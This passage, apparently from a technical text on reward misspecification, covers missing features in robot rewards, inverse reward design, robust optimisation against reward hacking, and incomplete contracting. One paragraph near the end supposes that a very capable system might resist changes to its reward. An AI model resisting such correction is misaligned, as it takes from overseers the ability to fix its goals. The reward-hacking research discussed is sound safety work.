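3. A linear fit finds a direction for each dimension among the 4,096 numbers that a frozen text encoder computes for every option.
4. After each choice, the system shows a person what it has inferred, such as "love" or "indifferent" for a dimension, and the person can correct it.

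About 450 people each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas, and another 449 did the same for films. The table shows the percentage-point changes in accuracy on choices left out of the fit.

| Comparison | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named directions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| People confirm or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| People choose a level for each inference | +2.3 | +2.6 |

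The last two rows show what feedback added to the named directions. Random directions are an easy baseline to beat. The ten directions with the most variation among the options predicted choices about films equally well but did worse on dilemmas.

Participants always preferred the corrected summaries of their preferences, even when the corrections had not improved accuracy. A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that a correction worked.

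This method mainly helps with underspecified features. Each named dimension is a direction in the encoder's existing output, so it can't separate two options that the encoder represents identically. Participants could change how much each of the ten dimensions counted, but couldn't add another. The first step is more useful for finding missing features, because a language model's list of reasons may include something the developers forgot.

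### What a new feature leaves unsettled

A new feature needs a weight, which old data may not determine. For example, if the two motions in each old comparison kept the same distance from the person, adding a distance feature leaves its weight underspecified.

Bobu and colleagues start with the push that revealed the problem, which involves the new feature. But a single push mostly shows whether the feature's cost weight should go up or down. Suppose the push reduces the total closeness to the person along the path by 6. With a step size of 0.1, the cost weight on closeness rises from 0 to 0.6, and with a step size of 0.5, to 3. The developer chose the step size, so the person may have to push several more times before the weight matches how much they care about closeness.

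Weights on former proxy features also need rechecking. In the earlier example with 100 situations, the robot penalised closeness to the laptop by 0.96 because the person usually sat there. If a developer adds closeness to the person but keeps the old constant and laptop weight, least squares on the same data gives the new feature a weight of only about −0.04, because the laptop feature already explains nearly everything and the new one is fitted only to what is left.

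Refitting all the weights together gives the right values, −1 for the person and 0 for the laptop. But only the two situations in which these features differ can distinguish their effects. If both situations were labeled wrongly, the fit would give −1 to the laptop and 0 to the person. A developer should therefore collect new data in which the person and the laptop are apart.

Bobu and colleagues' robot updates only the weight of the feature that a correction changes most, which is normally the new one. This protects the other weights from accidental changes, but also preserves any mistakes in them. Katz and colleagues update all the weights during training. For some drivers, their learned feature favoured turning right, and a high weight on the original heading feature cancelled this out, so using either feature without the other would have given a bad reward.

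Finally, the raw input may lack the information the feature needs. Katz and colleagues' network received the distance between two cars but not which one was ahead, so it gave the same rating to being in front of the other car as to being behind it. When they added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, one driver's feature distinguished the two positions and favoured being in front.

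Traces can hide such a gap. If the cup robot's input doesn't include the person's position, and the person stands still while teaching, the network can learn to avoid the part of the room where the person stood. It will seem to work until the person moves. Varying the person's position between traces would reveal the problem.

More input isn't always better. When given 97 numbers describing the arm and its surroundings, Bobu and colleagues' network often picked up accidental correlations because it had so few traces to learn from. They therefore used only positions or only orientations, depending on the feature. An automatic method for choosing between them was right about 85% of the time.

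### Treating the written reward as evidence

Sometimes nobody knows which feature is missing, or the robot has to act before anyone can teach it the feature. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the robot should then treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, rather than as a definition that holds everywhere.

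Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, and let w be a candidate for the weights they really want. The robot works out how it would behave under w̃ in the design setting and calculates the expected feature totals φ̃ of that behaviour. It then assumes that

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃),

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. A designer is thus likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the setting they tested. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate w.

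Suppose the designer tested a robot on dirt and grass, but it later encounters lava. No behaviour in the test touched lava, so the lava total in φ̃ is zero and the lava weight drops out of w·φ̃. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, even if it gives lava a weight of 0.

The robot also has to use this uncertainty when it plans. In this invented example, each step has a reward of −1 and the lava weight could be −5, 0 or 5.

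| Route | Steps | Lava cells | Reward if −5 | Reward if 0 | Reward if 5 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6 | 2 | −16 | −6 | 4 | −6 | −16 |
| Detour | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that maximises average reward walks through the lava, because planning with average rewards is the same as planning with average weights. A robot that maximises worst-case reward goes around the lava, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would also go around a pot of gold if it had never encountered gold.

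The worst case depends on what counts as zero, so the method needs a point of comparison. If that point is the starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. In the researchers' tests, comparing with the average feature totals from the design setting worked best.

### Avoiding lava without a lava feature

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world with dirt, grass and a target. The designer's map had no lava, but about 5% of the cells in the test maps did. In the simplest version, every terrain, including lava, had its own feature. Robots that took the reward literally ran into lava, while those using inverse reward design reliably avoided it.

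In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature. It received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain. The designer's reward was a weighted sum of these numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. Inverse reward design still kept the robot away from lava, with results similar to those in the simple version.

This works because lava looks different from the terrain in the design setting. For example, one of the 50 numbers might measure heat, and always be 0 on dirt and grass but 1 on lava. The design setting then provides no information about the weight on heat, so some plausible weights penalise it heavily and the cautious robot stays away from the lava.

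The method needs observations that distinguish lava from safe ground, though it doesn't need a feature called "lava". If lava and dirt produced the same observations, even planning for the worst case couldn't keep the robot off the lava. For the same reason, the method can't help the three-feature cup robot. It could help a robot whose input includes people's positions but whose designer tested it with nobody present.

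When the designer instead based the reward on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, every method did much worse. The classifier had to put each lava cell into one of these categories, and it was quite likely to label at least one lava cell as target. The method also had trouble recovering a suitable reward, because the classifier's output is not a weighted sum of the observations.

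The designer may also misunderstand the robot. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, imagine two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A designer who confuses the switches will write a reward that sends the robot to the wrong state. No single reward produces the right result both in the designer's mind and in reality, so inferring the "true" weights can't solve the problem. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose inferring which states the person expects the robot to reach or avoid, and asking them when this is unclear, though the robot must still be able to tell those states apart.

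### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from a known way of behaving, called the reference policy, instead of uncertain weights. It assumes that the written reward, or proxy, has a correlation r with the true reward in the situations this policy visits. The robot then looks for the policy that does best under the worst reward consistent with that correlation.

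If a new policy raises the normalised proxy reward by g, its true reward improves by at least

r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

χ² measures how far the situations the robot visits differ from those the reference policy visits. With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 2, the lower bound on improvement is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. If the robot achieves the same gain by going into less familiar situations, so that χ² = 5, the bound falls to 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4.

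This version assumes nothing about features, since the true reward can be any function of the state and action. But it assumes that the correlation holds and that the robot stays in situations the reference policy visits. In other situations, the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with weights of zero or more. This rules out many implausible rewards, so the robot can be less cautious, but the method no longer guards against a missing feature. Liu and colleagues tested both versions against ORPO, an earlier method that maximises the proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy. In their traffic task, the proxy rewards speed, while the true reward counts commuting time. In their pandemic task, the proxy leaves out political cost. A return of 0 equals the reference policy's return.

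| Task | Method | True return | Worst case, proxy's features | Worst case, true reward's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | ORPO | 16.91 | −0.69 | −0.83 |
| Traffic | Any correlated reward | 12.70 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Traffic | Known features only | 16.46 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Pandemic | ORPO | −1.04 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Pandemic | Any correlated reward | 1.25 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Pandemic | Known features only | 3.65 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

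In both tasks, the version with known features appeared to improve on the reference policy until the researchers included the missing feature. The more general version was unaffected, but its true return in traffic was about a quarter lower than ORPO's. Caution doesn't always lower performance, however, since both new versions earned a higher true reward than ORPO in the pandemic task.

The general version doesn't guarantee much either. Its worst-case return across all correlated rewards was −268 in traffic and −63 in the pandemic. These returns are far better than ORPO's, which were about −20,000 and −5 million, but still much worse than the reference policy's.

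The method also depends on r, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. A high correlation doesn't show that the features are complete. In the example with 100 situations, closeness to the laptop had a correlation of 0.96 with a requirement about people.

### Requirements that nobody can write in advance

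Both kinds of remedy treat a missing feature as a gap to fill or work around. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that such gaps are normal and largely unavoidable. They compare a reward function to a contract, which would be complete only if it specified the reward for every action in every situation.

Economists and legal scholars have long held that people can rarely write such contracts. The parties may fail to imagine a situation, or decide that covering it isn't worth the effort. They may not be able to describe it clearly or check whether it occurred. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a court decide.

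Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room and doesn't mention vases. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it. Law and custom add an unwritten term to the contract, and the worker can predict that people would blame them for breaking the vase. A robot with the same reward has no such term and knocks the vase over.

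In this proposal, the robot would have to predict whether the community would judge an action wrong in that particular situation, and count that judgment against the action, rather than follow a programmed rule about vases. Breaking a vase may be fine if the boxes contain medical equipment for an emergency, unless the people who need the equipment consider the vase sacred.

They argue by analogy and present their central claim as a conjecture. The analogy is strongest for requirements that people would recognise immediately but nobody thought to write down. Language models may help here, since Wojtowicz and colleagues could use one to list ordinary reasons for a choice. But the worker can also see the vase, and knowing every social norm wouldn't help a robot whose input doesn't show the vase.

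The economics of contracts also suggests that weakening rewards for what can be measured can reduce harm until the missing feature is added. Paying teachers by test scores can lead them to neglect skills that tests don't measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Likewise, if a robot can't measure how comfortable people are, a smaller reward for speed gives it less reason to pass close to them.

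Developers can compute a new feature on old motions only if they kept the raw recordings, rather than just feature totals, and the sensors captured the relevant information. Developers who plan for revision also need a way for people to report problems and someone with the authority to change the features. The regular updates in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model are not enough, because they only allow a choice among attributes already on a list.

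A very capable system might resist such changes because they would lower its reward as currently written. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call their discussion of this case speculative. They suggest that an agent uncertain about its reward may value human input, so the first version of the reward matters for how easily people can replace it.

### Choosing a response

The following table compares the responses for the four faults that can make a robot carry hot coffee too close to someone.

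| | Add the feature | Act cautiously | Plan for revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed from people | About ten traces or 100 choices, plus data for the weights | A record of the design setting, or a reference policy and an estimate of r | Continuing review and authority to make changes |
| Cost in performance | Small if the feature is accurate | Detours and missed opportunities | Pauses, and any harm before the revision |
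| Wrong weight | Doesn't help | Helps if the design setting left the weight open | Allows a correction |
| Underspecified feature | Doesn't help | Helps | Allows new data |
| Missing feature, information in the input | Helps | Helps if the method uses that information | Allows a new feature |
| Information not in the input | Doesn't help | Helps only if familiar behaviour is already safe | Allows a new sensor |

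Planning for revision can address every fault because it lets people choose another remedy later, but it doesn't prevent harm by itself. If the cup robot has no camera, adding one may take months. Until then, the robot could keep to a path that is safe wherever people normally stand, or stop when someone enters the room, if a door sensor can detect that.

Caution can also help people find the missing feature. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be essential for robots to ask the designer follow-up questions, since a robot that only avoids unfamiliar things never learns which are harmless. A robot that stops at the edge of the lava could show the designer what it has found and ask whether to cross. The answer would give the robot a first example for learning a new feature.
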